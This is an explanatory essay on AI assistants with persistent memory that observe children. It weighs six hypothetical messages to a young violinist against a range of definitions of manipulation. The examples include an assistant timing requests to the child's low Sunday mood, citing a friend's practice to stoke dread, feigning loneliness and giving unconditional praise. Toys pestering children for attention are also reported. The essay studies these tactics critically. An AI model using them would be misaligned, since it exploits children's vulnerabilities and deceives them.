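# Motivating or Manipulating Children: AI Assistants That Continuously Observe Minors

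## What an always-present assistant knows about a child, and what it can say

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. Children use assistants in phone chatbots, smart speakers, talking toys and school tutoring software. Unlike early chatbots, many current ones keep a record of earlier conversations, and some toys and wearables also pick up speech that isn't addressed to them. After a few months, such an assistant can hold a lot of information about what a child wants, what she fears and when she gives in. It can use that information in its messages to get her to practise, study, go to bed or come back the next day.

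Parents and music teachers use the same sort of knowledge all the time, and people rarely object. It is hard to say which uses are legitimate motivation and which are manipulation. *Motivation* means any influence meant to get someone to start or keep doing something, whether or not the influence is legitimate. For now, *manipulation* means roughly influence that works by misleading or pressuring a person, or by getting around their judgement, though rival definitions come later. *Continuous observation* means collecting information about a child across many hours and settings, through stored conversations, sensors or linked accounts. A *child model* is what a system has stored or inferred about one child's habits, moods, fears, goals and reactions, and can use in later responses.

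The example used from here on is invented. An 11-year-old is learning the violin and wants to play at a concert in nine days. Her assistant has learned two things she never told it: she gives in most easily on Sunday evenings, when she is low, and she dreads falling behind her friend Lena.

### From one conversation to a child model

The girl types that the concert is in nine days and that she keeps getting one bar wrong. Each time the language model replies, it receives the conversation so far as input, so it can still mention the hard bar ten minutes later. A new conversation starts without that input, so the model can't mention the bar unless another part of the product has saved the information.

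The other part is persistent memory, the use of information from earlier conversations in later ones. Software saves notes about the user and copies the relevant ones into the model's input next time. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, launched in April 2024 and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a coming trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews many past chats and saves what seems useful without being asked. The 2026 version also updates its notes as time passes. If it noted that the girl had a concert in nine days, then ten days later it would change the note to record that she had played or missed it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own scores, in which factual recall rose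 from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

Research on what such notes contain has covered only adults. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Of the 2,050 saved memories in those histories, only 4% followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to save or forget something; ChatGPT created the rest unasked. About half (52%) held psychological information, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions, and a child's dread of falling behind a friend would be the same type of entry. OpenAI's stated policy was that the system should not save sensitive details such as health unless the user asked, yet 35% of the participants had health information in memory. A language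 model did most of the labelling and the researchers checked samples by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

An assistant can learn about a child from more than typed text. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, covers three AI toys: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Some AI toys listen all the time, so they pick up background conversation and family discussions as well as what the child says to them. Besides transcripts, the reviewers list data on when and for how long a child uses the toy, the emotional tone of her speech, and what makes her engage or disengage.

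An assistant can also learn about a child from linked accounts. ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and teenagers with eligible accounts can also connect health data. School software adds other records. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026) gives the example of a platform that logs a young child's reading errors. Wearables could collect information during the rest of the day. Amazon owns Bee, a wearable assistant that turns things its owner mentions in conversation into draft emails and calendar entries.

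The last step produces statements that nobody typed or spoke. Suppose the assistant has sent the violinist 40 practice requests since September. She picked up the violin after 8 of the 10 that arrived on a Sunday evening (80%) and after 6 of the 30 that arrived at other times (20%). Software that picks the sending time with the best record will pick Sunday evening. It needs only a table of times and reactions to do this, not a written note that "she is low on Sundays".

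Such a table can't show why she gives in. Perhaps her lesson is on Monday and Sunday is the last chance to prepare. In the invented case, the low mood is the true explanation by definition, but a real system would have to guess. Common Sense Media found current toys' guesses unreliable, and its reviewers point out that a child who asks a toy many questions about dinosaurs may only have noticed that it answers them well.

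### Stored, inferred, used

It is useful to distinguish between what an assistant stores about a child, what it infers, and what it uses. The *stored* material is the raw record of transcripts, recordings, saved notes and session times. The *inferred* material is whatever the system has concluded from that record. The *used* material is any part of the other two that affects the wording or timing of a particular message.

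An ordinary memory list mixes what users said with what the assistant inferred. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each memory followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were due to the rater lacking access to files that users had uploaded, but other memories went well beyond what the user had written. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is harmless and probably right, but the note looks exactly like a fact the person had stated. The note "Dreads falling behind Lena" would look the same whether the girl had confessed it or had only asked three times in a week how much other children practise.

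It is harder to see how an assistant uses information about a user than to see what it has stored. OpenAI states that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Mentions, memories and chats also have separate controls. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a topic less often but does not delete the underlying chat. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and turning memory off does not delete any chats.

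So if the violinist's mother opened such a summary and found nothing about Sundays, she would have learned little. The system might store the session times without having drawn the conclusion from them. It might draw the conclusion each time it needs it and never save it. Or it might use the conclusion only to decide when to send a message, so the message's wording would not reveal it.

### How many children, and which products

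The best recent figures come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026. It found that 67% had used a chatbot, 24% used AI of some kind every day, 38% had used AI learning tools, and 44% reported using AI on a school computer or tablet. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, the kind of talk that adds most quickly to an assistant's model of a child. But only 5% of all the children said they would turn to a chatbot first with such problems.

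Many children the violinist's age use AI chatbots, even though the most popular ones officially require users to be 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,211 children, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. Across ages 9 to 12, the figure was just under half, compared with 58% in the March survey, though different wording may explain the gap. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed AI "a lot".

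In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 64% used chatbots (Axios, *AI moves into family life*) and nearly a third used them daily (Engadget, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*). 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Michael Robb of Common Sense Media presented a survey from spring 2025 in which 72% of teenagers had used "AI companions", meaning apps built for an ongoing relationship with an artificial character. That is more than Pew found for all chatbots half a year later, so many of those teenagers probably counted general chatbots as companions.

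These numbers measure use and don't show how many children have persistent memory switched on, but the default settings give a hint. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, when a parent links a teenager's account, saved memories are on by default where the feature is available. The parent can switch them off but cannot read the conversations. Google has been more restrictive with younger children. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini Under 13* describes Google's product as the first major chatbot intended for children under 13. A parent has to enable it, and Google does not offer these children the Keep Activity setting, which controls whether chats are saved. Google also advises parents to explain that Gemini is not a friend or a place for secrets.

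Younger children mostly encounter AI through speakers and toys. About six in ten parents of children aged 2 to 8 report that their child talks to a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, according to Brookings. The evidence on toys is thinner. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying an AI toy, based on an SSRS survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8 in December 2025. The share who own one must be smaller, because that figure includes parents who only considered buying. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two toys after consumer advocates tested them, and California plans to pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 3 December 2026) reports a wider removal,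 with stricter checks for the toys that remain.

Several forms of continuous observation are already on sale, including chatbots and companion apps with persistent memory, listening toys, and at least one wearable, Bee, that works from its owner's conversations. Bee's makers publish no figures for minors. Other devices have only been shown at trade shows. Android Central described a Motorola pendant, shown in January 2026, that would record nearby sound and video at all times. Motorola calls it a proof of concept. Android Authority's *This desktop robot companion is also an AI wearable* (2026) describes a robot that doubles as a pendant and gathers context about its owner all day. OpenAI's home device, a mobile speaker meant as a humanlike companion, was still only a reported plan when Axios wrote about it in July.

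None of these products combines all the data streams into one model of a child. The violinist's assistant is a composite, but each of its features, including starting conversations, has a counterpart on the market or in a prototype. Vosloo and Aptel (2025) noted in *Beyond algorithms*, written for UNICEF, that companion apps already start conversations. They expected unprompted check-ins and the tracking of users' goals to spread to ordinary chatbots.

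### Six messages

With nine days left before the concert, the assistant can send many different messages to try to get the girl to practise or to keep talking. Six of them serve as fixed test cases. The last column lists what the assistant needs to know to send each one.

| Message | What the girl receives | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The reminder | "You wanted to play this at the concert. Start with the hard bar?" | Her goal and the bar that goes wrong, both of which she mentioned |
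| The star | A sticker for each practice session | That a session took place |
| The praise | "You're incredible, I'm so proud of you" | Nothing particular to her |
| The comparison | "Lena has already practised today" | Her dread of falling behind Lena, and a claim about Lena's day |
| The sad goodbye | "I'll be lonely if you stop now" | That she is about to leave |
| The timed prompt | An ordinary request to practise, sent on Sunday evening because she resists least then | A record of when she has given in before |

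Some of these resemble what toys on sale already do. Common Sense Media found toys that hand out virtual coins and gems. Miko 3 told a tester that their chats "make me so happy", and when a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to win back attention.

The messages vary more in how much knowledge they require than their tone suggests. A toy with no memory could produce the praise and the sad goodbye. The comparison requires information about a second child, who may not know it is being shared, and its wording leaves open whether Lena has really practised. The timed prompt depends most on long observation and is the hardest for an outsider to spot, because its text can match the reminder word for word. The two then differ only in when the message is sent and why that time was chosen.

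## What makes an influence manipulative

The reminder and the timed prompt can have the same wording, so what makes only one of them manipulative must be what the girl doesn't know, the state she is in, or why the software sent the message at that moment. Philosophers have proposed definitions of manipulation since the late 1970s without agreeing on one, and AI researchers have recently added several more.

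### Persuasion, incentives, coercion, deception and nudges

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out two ways to influence a person's decision, which are to change her options or to change how she understands them. *Rational persuasion*, which is not manipulation, gives her honest reasons that she can examine and reject. The reminder is an example, as long as the child does want to play at the concert and the bar does go wrong.

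An *incentive* changes the options by adding a reward, such as a sticker for practising. Susser and colleagues count an open offer that she can refuse as a kind of persuasion, since the choice remains hers. *Coercion* leaves her only one acceptable option, for example by locking her tablet until she has played for half an hour, and it depends on her understanding what is going on.

*Deception* means causing a false belief, for example by telling her that the concert is two days earlier than it is. Susser and colleagues treat nearly all deception as manipulation, but they hold that manipulation doesn't require deception, because true statements can steer people too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes.

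A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term, and their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts certain foods within easy reach. Leaving the violin out on the music stand would also be a nudge. Susser and colleagues hold that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not hidden and do not exploit a weakness.

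### The philosophers' accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They count an influence as hidden if the person is unaware of it or if it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. For example, smokers can see the graphic warnings on cigarette packs and can work out roughly why they are there. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them so that people would drink instead of smoke, the influence would be hidden even though the pictures were in plain view.

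The only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the manipulator intentionally hides the influence. Manipulation works by exploiting a weakness, and tailoring the influence to one person's weaknesses makes it more effective and more worrying. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article by the same three authors, makes both targeting and exploitation part of the definition of online manipulation.

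*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) challenges the hidden-influence view with a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet this looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips aren't manipulation. In their view, Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and otherwise she made her own decision, though for a bad reason. That reply is hard to accept when the target is an 11-year-old, who may see that someone is trying to make her feel guilty but have little practice at setting the guilt aside.

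Klenk's second objection is that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk worries that policymakers would then educate the targets and leave the salesmen alone. The objection is only partly fair, because Susser and colleagues also define *manipulative practices* as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick could be one of these whether or not a particular buyer falls for it.

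Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Literally, *bypassing reason* means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly any influence meets that standard, and a guilt trip certainly doesn't. A looser reading covers every non-rational influence, including gruesome anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview.

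Several philosophers have therefore taken a middle position, in which the manipulator makes the person's reasoning work worse rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo's version includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Practising only out of dread of falling behind Lena would be an example. The difficulty is that "reason" can mean many things, such as what is good for her, what she believes is good for her, or what morality requires, and each account needs to specify which meaning it uses.

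Noggle observed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that people who would never assault or steal from anyone often manipulate their friends and loved ones. The *trickery* account, which goes back in part to that paper, holds that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. The ideals are that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. The account fits Iago's treatment of Othello very well, but it doesn't fit nagging, which seems manipulative even though a teenager who nags for a new phone need not deceive anyone.

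Noggle and Barnhill also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the ideals the influencer believes in, an approach Werner (2024) calls influencer-centered in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Barnhill considers what is actually in the interest of the person being influenced. The difference matters for software, which may have no beliefs about ideals.

The *pressure* account places manipulation on a scale between persuasion and coercion. Writing about medical consent in 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will obviously be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The account easily covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but not pure misdirection, because the victim feels no pressure. Most of its defenders accept this and say only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

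An obvious repair is to count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow did roughly that in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The working formula of misleading, pressuring or getting around someone's judgement also lists alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a list doesn't explain what its items have in common. Noggle's own answer, from 2025, is that manipulation always induces a mistake, either a faulty belief or feeling, or an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argued, also in 2025, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and that influence is manipulative when it resembles clear cases of manipulation.

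A list is good enough for sorting six messages. Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

On Klenk's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if they (a) aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and (b) disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk calls this *careless influence*. Mike's guilt trip qualifies, and so does the salesman's appeal to pride, whether or not anyone sees through it.

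Klenk counts an influence as manipulative when the person using it doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the person being influenced. This definition covers many ordinary influences. A shop owner who plays cheerful music doesn't care whether the music reveals a reason to buy. Parents of small children often use whatever method gets the child's shoes on, because the child can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts such results and says that manipulation, so defined, is often permissible. But then calling an influence "manipulative" is no longer a criticism, and we need a second theory to say which careless influences are wrong.

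### Definitions written for AI

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by an AI system might use, and the problems with each, rather than offering a single definition.

- *Incentive*: changing the person would increase the reward the system receives in training. An incentive alone proves little, since a system may never act on it.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Nobody has an agreed way to measure this.
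- *Covertness*: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. People can be ignorant of the decision rule, of the training, or of the fact that a system is running at all, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance counts.
- *Harm*: on the definition they cite, the person would have been better off on balance without the action. This requires a judgement about which changes in people are bad, and about what would have happened otherwise.

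They think an influence probably has to be covert to be manipulative, because someone who knows about it and meaningfully assents has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't assent has been coerced. Janice's case poses the same problem for this view as before.

They also argue against counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. The violinist's assistant would likewise be useless if it had no effect on her playing.

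The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The word "full" causes a problem when the definition is applied to children. An 11-year-old rarely fully understands why a language model produced one sentence and not another, so on a strict reading even the reminder would count as manipulation. A sensible reading has to require only that she understand the facts that would matter to her decision.

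*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a version of the bypassing account. It defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It separates *process harm*, the damage to the person's deliberation, which occurs in every case, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. Practising is probably good for the violinist, but a message that got her to practise and left her better off could still do process harm.

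Most of these definitions involve covertness, but not always in the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good proxy for manipulation, since more covert influence is more manipulative on average, though relying on it backfires in some cases.

### If some framing is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges say that nudges need no special justification. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it when they hear the survival rate. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. They argue that because every presentation pushes people one way or another, choosing the push deliberately can't be manipulative. An assistant that sends practice requests likewise has to send them at some time.

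The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the fact that people always face some accidental non-rational influence doesn't by itself justify using such influence on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival out on purpose.

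The reply is sound, but it shows only that unavoidability isn't an excuse, not that deliberate framing is always wrong. The encyclopedia reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. In the violinist's case, the software has to choose some time, but instead of the time when she is least able to refuse, it could use an hour she picked herself, one when she is rested, or the same hour for every child.

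### The disclosure test and its limits

A simple check for hidden influence is the *disclosure test*. An influence passes if it would still work after someone explained its method to the person, and if the influencer could defend it to her. The reminder passes easily. The timed prompt would be hard to defend to a child, because the explanation would be something like "I'm asking now because on Sunday evenings you're usually too low to say no."

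It is fair to ask how much the explanation has to include. Sunstein has asked whether a government that prints graphic health warnings must also disclose the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because people can already guess roughly how such warnings work. The explanation does need to include whatever would overturn that guess. The girl, for example, would wrongly guess that a practice request arrives on Sunday because of the calendar.

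However, an openly announced guilt trip passes the test. Mike could tell Janice exactly what he is doing, and she would probably still cancel. He could also defend it sincerely, since in Barnhill's story he believes Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents. Rejecting his defence requires an independent idea of which appeals to guilt are acceptable, and the test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

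The test is also hard to apply to young children. A four-year-old may not understand the explanation at all, so we learn nothing from whether the influence survives it. One could give the explanation to a parent instead, but that raises questions about consent and upbringing. The test can wrongly count harmless influences as manipulative, too. For example, a teacher might tell jokes backstage to keep a nervous child from thinking about the audience, and explaining this to the child might spoil the effect.

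In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a language model with a harmful hidden objective for advice. Some used an interface that named the model's manipulative tactics, explained how these might affect the reader, and showed which hidden incentive they served. The beliefs of those who used it moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of those who didn't. So a good explanation can remove much of a hidden influence's effect, as the hidden-influence account would predict.

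But the explanation has to be good. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which disclosure alone failed or backfired: people gave biased advice too much weight, felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised the manipulation and behaved as before. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective at reducing manipulation. Such a label shows where a message came from, but not how it influences people. Smith and colleagues also refined their interface with twelve people aged 22 to 35, and a child could easily fail to understand an explanation suited to them.

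An influence that stops working when someone explains it deserves suspicion, but one that keeps working may be honest or may just be strong. The judgment therefore depends mostly on the second half of the test, whether the influencer can defend the influence.

### Six messages under nine accounts

None of these authors discusses the violinist, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. They assume that the reminder is honest, that the stickers are there only to encourage practice, that the assistant praises the girl however she played, that it mentions Lena because of the girl's dread, and that it is not lonely. "Yes" means the influence is manipulative.

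| Account | Reminder | Star | Praise | Comparison | Sad goodbye | Timed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, loose reading | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, later mistake (Noggle) | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
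| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All four features together (Carroll and colleagues) | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Without full awareness or understanding (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circumventing the capacity to reason (Akbulut and colleagues) | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

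The table omits the literal reading of "bypassing reason" because nearly every answer would be "No." Requiring all four of Carroll and colleagues' features produces so many "Depends" answers because one of them is harm, which depends on the outcome. Under that requirement, the comparison was manipulation if it leaves her anxious about Lena for a year, but not if it gets her through the concert happily.

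The reminder is not manipulative under any of the nine accounts, but the comparison is plainly manipulative under eight of them. The comparison is no less manipulative if Lena really has practised. The assistant picked that fact because it frightens the child, and it has little bearing on whether she should work on the hard bar.

The sad goodbye gets a "Depends" from the hidden-influence account because the answer depends on what the girl believes. If she believes that the assistant will be lonely, it has deceived her, and that is manipulation. If she knows it won't be, the goodbye is an open guilt trip, which Susser and colleagues don't count as manipulation. Oddly, the same sentence would then manipulate a younger brother who believed it, but not her.

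On most accounts, whether the praise is manipulative depends on whether it is true and whether the child takes it as a judgement of her playing. A child normally assumes that "you're incredible" has something to do with how she played. If the assistant sends it after every session, good or bad, that assumption is false and she has no easy way of finding out. Klenk's account is simpler to apply. It classes the praise as manipulative because a message sent however she played can't have been chosen to show her anything.

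### The star

Only Klenk's account clearly counts the star sticker as manipulative. The sticker doesn't show the child why the violin is worth practising, and a designer who chose stickers because they raise the number of sessions would have chosen them whether or not they did. For Susser and colleagues, the sticker is an open incentive, since an 11-year-old knows what it is for, and she can refuse it.

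Here the hidden-influence account seems closer to the truth. If the star is manipulation, then so are pocket money for chores and a medal at a swimming race, and the word no longer distinguishes the influences that parents would want to keep out of their homes. Stickers could still be unwise without being manipulative. They might weaken her interest in music, which is an empirical question about rewards.

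The hidden-influence verdict depends on the assumption about the company's purpose, though. Suppose the company found that stickers do little for practice but bring children back to the app every day, and kept the stickers for that reason. The sticker would look the same, and the girl would still think it was about the violin. The case would be like the cigarette warning paid for by the alcohol lobby, and the verdict would change from "No" to "Yes".

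### The timed prompt

Susser and colleagues discuss two cases similar to the timed prompt. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on an internal Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed" or "useless", which advertisers could use. Facebook denied that the features were for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues write that if the company did this, it was manipulative beyond any doubt. In the second case, Uber's app urged drivers to stay on the road by telling them how close they were to some arbitrary earnings figure. They judge that this wasn't manipulation, since it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted. But they would worry about a hypothetical version that timed the notifications to drivers' bills coming due, without the drivers knowing. The timed prompt closely resembles that version.

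The accounts on which the prompt isn't clearly manipulative also have some merit. The prompt doesn't give the girl a false belief about the concert or the bar, and it uses her sadness but didn't cause it. On Noggle's later account, pressure is manipulative when it gets someone to act against her own better judgement. But the girl wants to play at the concert, so by giving in on Sunday she may be doing what she thinks best. On the pressure account, the prompt is an ordinary, unobjectionable request.

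Parents also choose their moments. A mother who waits until after dinner to bring up the violin is using what she knows about her daughter, and few people would call it manipulation. She might wait because the girl is fed and calm by then and can think about it, or because the girl is too tired to argue. Only in the second case does the timing depend on the girl's judgement working badly. The middle position on bypassing reason draws this distinction, and it is the most convincing ground for calling the timed prompt manipulative. The benefit of practising affects how bad the prompt is, but it doesn't change how the prompt got the child to practise.

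If Sunday requests worked because she had a lesson on Monday, and not because her mood was low, the same message would be harmless, since it would appeal to her reasons rather than bypass them. The software may not be able to tell these two cases apart using its table of times and reactions.

### Can a system without clear intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. The send-time software doesn't intend to hide anything, and people at the company may not have thought about Sundays at all. By that definition, perhaps nobody manipulated the girl.

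Even among people, that requirement looks too strong. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others simply by aiming to get them to do what he wants while being reckless about how, and that he need not be aware of this. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to treat influence by software. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that algorithms never manipulate. One can say that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". One can also define manipulation as influence exerted without concern for how it works, as Klenk does, or trace it to designers who took too little care.

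Carroll and colleagues try to define intent without a theory of the machine's mind. One proposal they cite, modelled on criminal law, has four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action causes the result, and the result benefits it. The send-time software meets all four. It could have sent the request on Wednesday, it records whether she played, its table predicts that Sunday works better, and it counts more sessions as success. So it intends, in this thin sense, that she practises. It doesn't intend to exploit her low mood, because nothing in the table represents mood. This case is very close to Baron's combination of an aim with recklessness about the means.

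A related test is whether the system adapts. Suppose the girl became harder to persuade on Sundays and easier on Wednesdays. If the prompts moved to Wednesday, the system would be tracking when she is easiest to persuade, however one describes its state of mind. A single Sunday prompt sent while the software was still trying out times at random would not show this. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent partly to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern.

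Klenk raised a more radical possibility in 2021. If a machine can't understand what a reason is, it can't aim to reveal reasons, and then perhaps every influence it has is careless, including the reminder. Current language models, unlike a table of sending times, can explain why nine days is a short time to fix a hard bar and respond sensibly when a child disagrees. This obstacle therefore looks less serious now, although whether producing good reasons amounts to caring about them is still an open question.

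In practice, the designers' choices are easier to examine. Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would still have chosen a notification if it had revealed no reasons to the user. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for their systems' safety even when those systems do things nobody foresaw. Someone at the company decided that the software should learn from the times when a child gives in, and that person could have foreseen that the child would be having a bad evening on some of those occasions.

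## Why a child's agreement does not settle the question

Suppose the company explains everything to the violinist, including that the practice requests arrive on Sunday evenings because she gives in most easily then. She replies, "That's fine, I want to get better." Her reply would mostly settle the matter if she were 40, but it settles much less at 11 because the assistant may have helped to teach her what counts as fine.

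### The endorsement argument

The reasoning behind that worry has five steps:

1. Influence on an adult is often acceptable if she would endorse it once she understood how it works.
2. Her endorsement counts because she judges the influence by standards that it didn't give her.
3. A child's standards, meaning her ideas about what is worth doing and how people should treat her, are still forming.
4. An assistant that talks with her every day for years helps to form them.
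5. So her later approval may be a product of the influence, and if it is, it can't justify the influence.

The violinist's life at 16 might depend on what her assistant praised. In one version, the assistant spent five years praising discipline and sending Sunday prompts, and she plays in a youth orchestra and is glad it pushed her. In another, it spent five years praising rest and balance, and she gave up the violin at 12 and is glad nobody pushed her. She approves of how she was treated in both versions, so we can't use her approval to judge which assistant treated her well.

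In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro sets out a strict reading of Kant on which force, coercion and deception are wrong because they take away a person's chance to accept or refuse what someone proposes. On that reading, if a man's friend tricks him into a good investment, the friend has wronged him even if he is later grateful. His later approval is at most evidence that he would have agreed beforehand, and it is good evidence only if his standards stayed the same. Nobody's standards are free of all influence, but the argument requires only that the influence being examined didn't supply the standards by which the person approves of it.

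A child's standards are still forming, and they form at different speeds. PLATO's *What Is a Child?*, a commentary from an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, describes children who reflect reliably and are often clear about the principles by which they choose among their desires. The violinist knows that she wants to play at the concert, and she can judge whether a reminder helps. She has probably never thought about whether it is right to use someone's low mood to get them to agree to something. Her agreement to the reminder therefore counts for more than her agreement to the timed prompt.

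The claim that an assistant shapes a child's standards has the least direct evidence. Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* and found that children form social ties with chatbots, but they list long-term research among the most pressing gaps. Older research on television offers indirect support. In the *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, written for the American Psychological Association, Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) report that a single commercial can change which brand a child prefers, and that a child can still like the product a week later after forgetting the ad. Liking a product is very different from having a standard for how people should treat you, but a child who has forgotten where an attitude came from can't make allowances for its source. The claim is plausible for an assistant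 that a child confides in every day, but weak for an app that sends one reminder.

Even if every step of this argument holds, it only removes one defence of the influence and doesn't show that the influence was wrong. If years with an assistant tend to make a child approve of it, her complaints are more informative than her approval, because she makes them in spite of that tendency. Children also complain about things that are good for them, such as baths and bedtimes, so a complaint doesn't prove much on its own, but an adult should look into it.

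### Approval from a standpoint the assistant did not shape

An obvious fix is to look for approval that the assistant did not influence. If the girl told her teacher in the spring, before she had the assistant, that she wanted to play at the concert, that goal can be used to check what the assistant does in the autumn.

Consulting what a child wanted earlier works for a while, but children outgrow their goals, and nobody should hold a 14-year-old to what she wanted at 8. A child who has had a talking toy since she was 3 has no earlier view to consult. One could instead ask whether the adult she would have become without the assistant would approve, but whoever imagines that adult also decides what she values.

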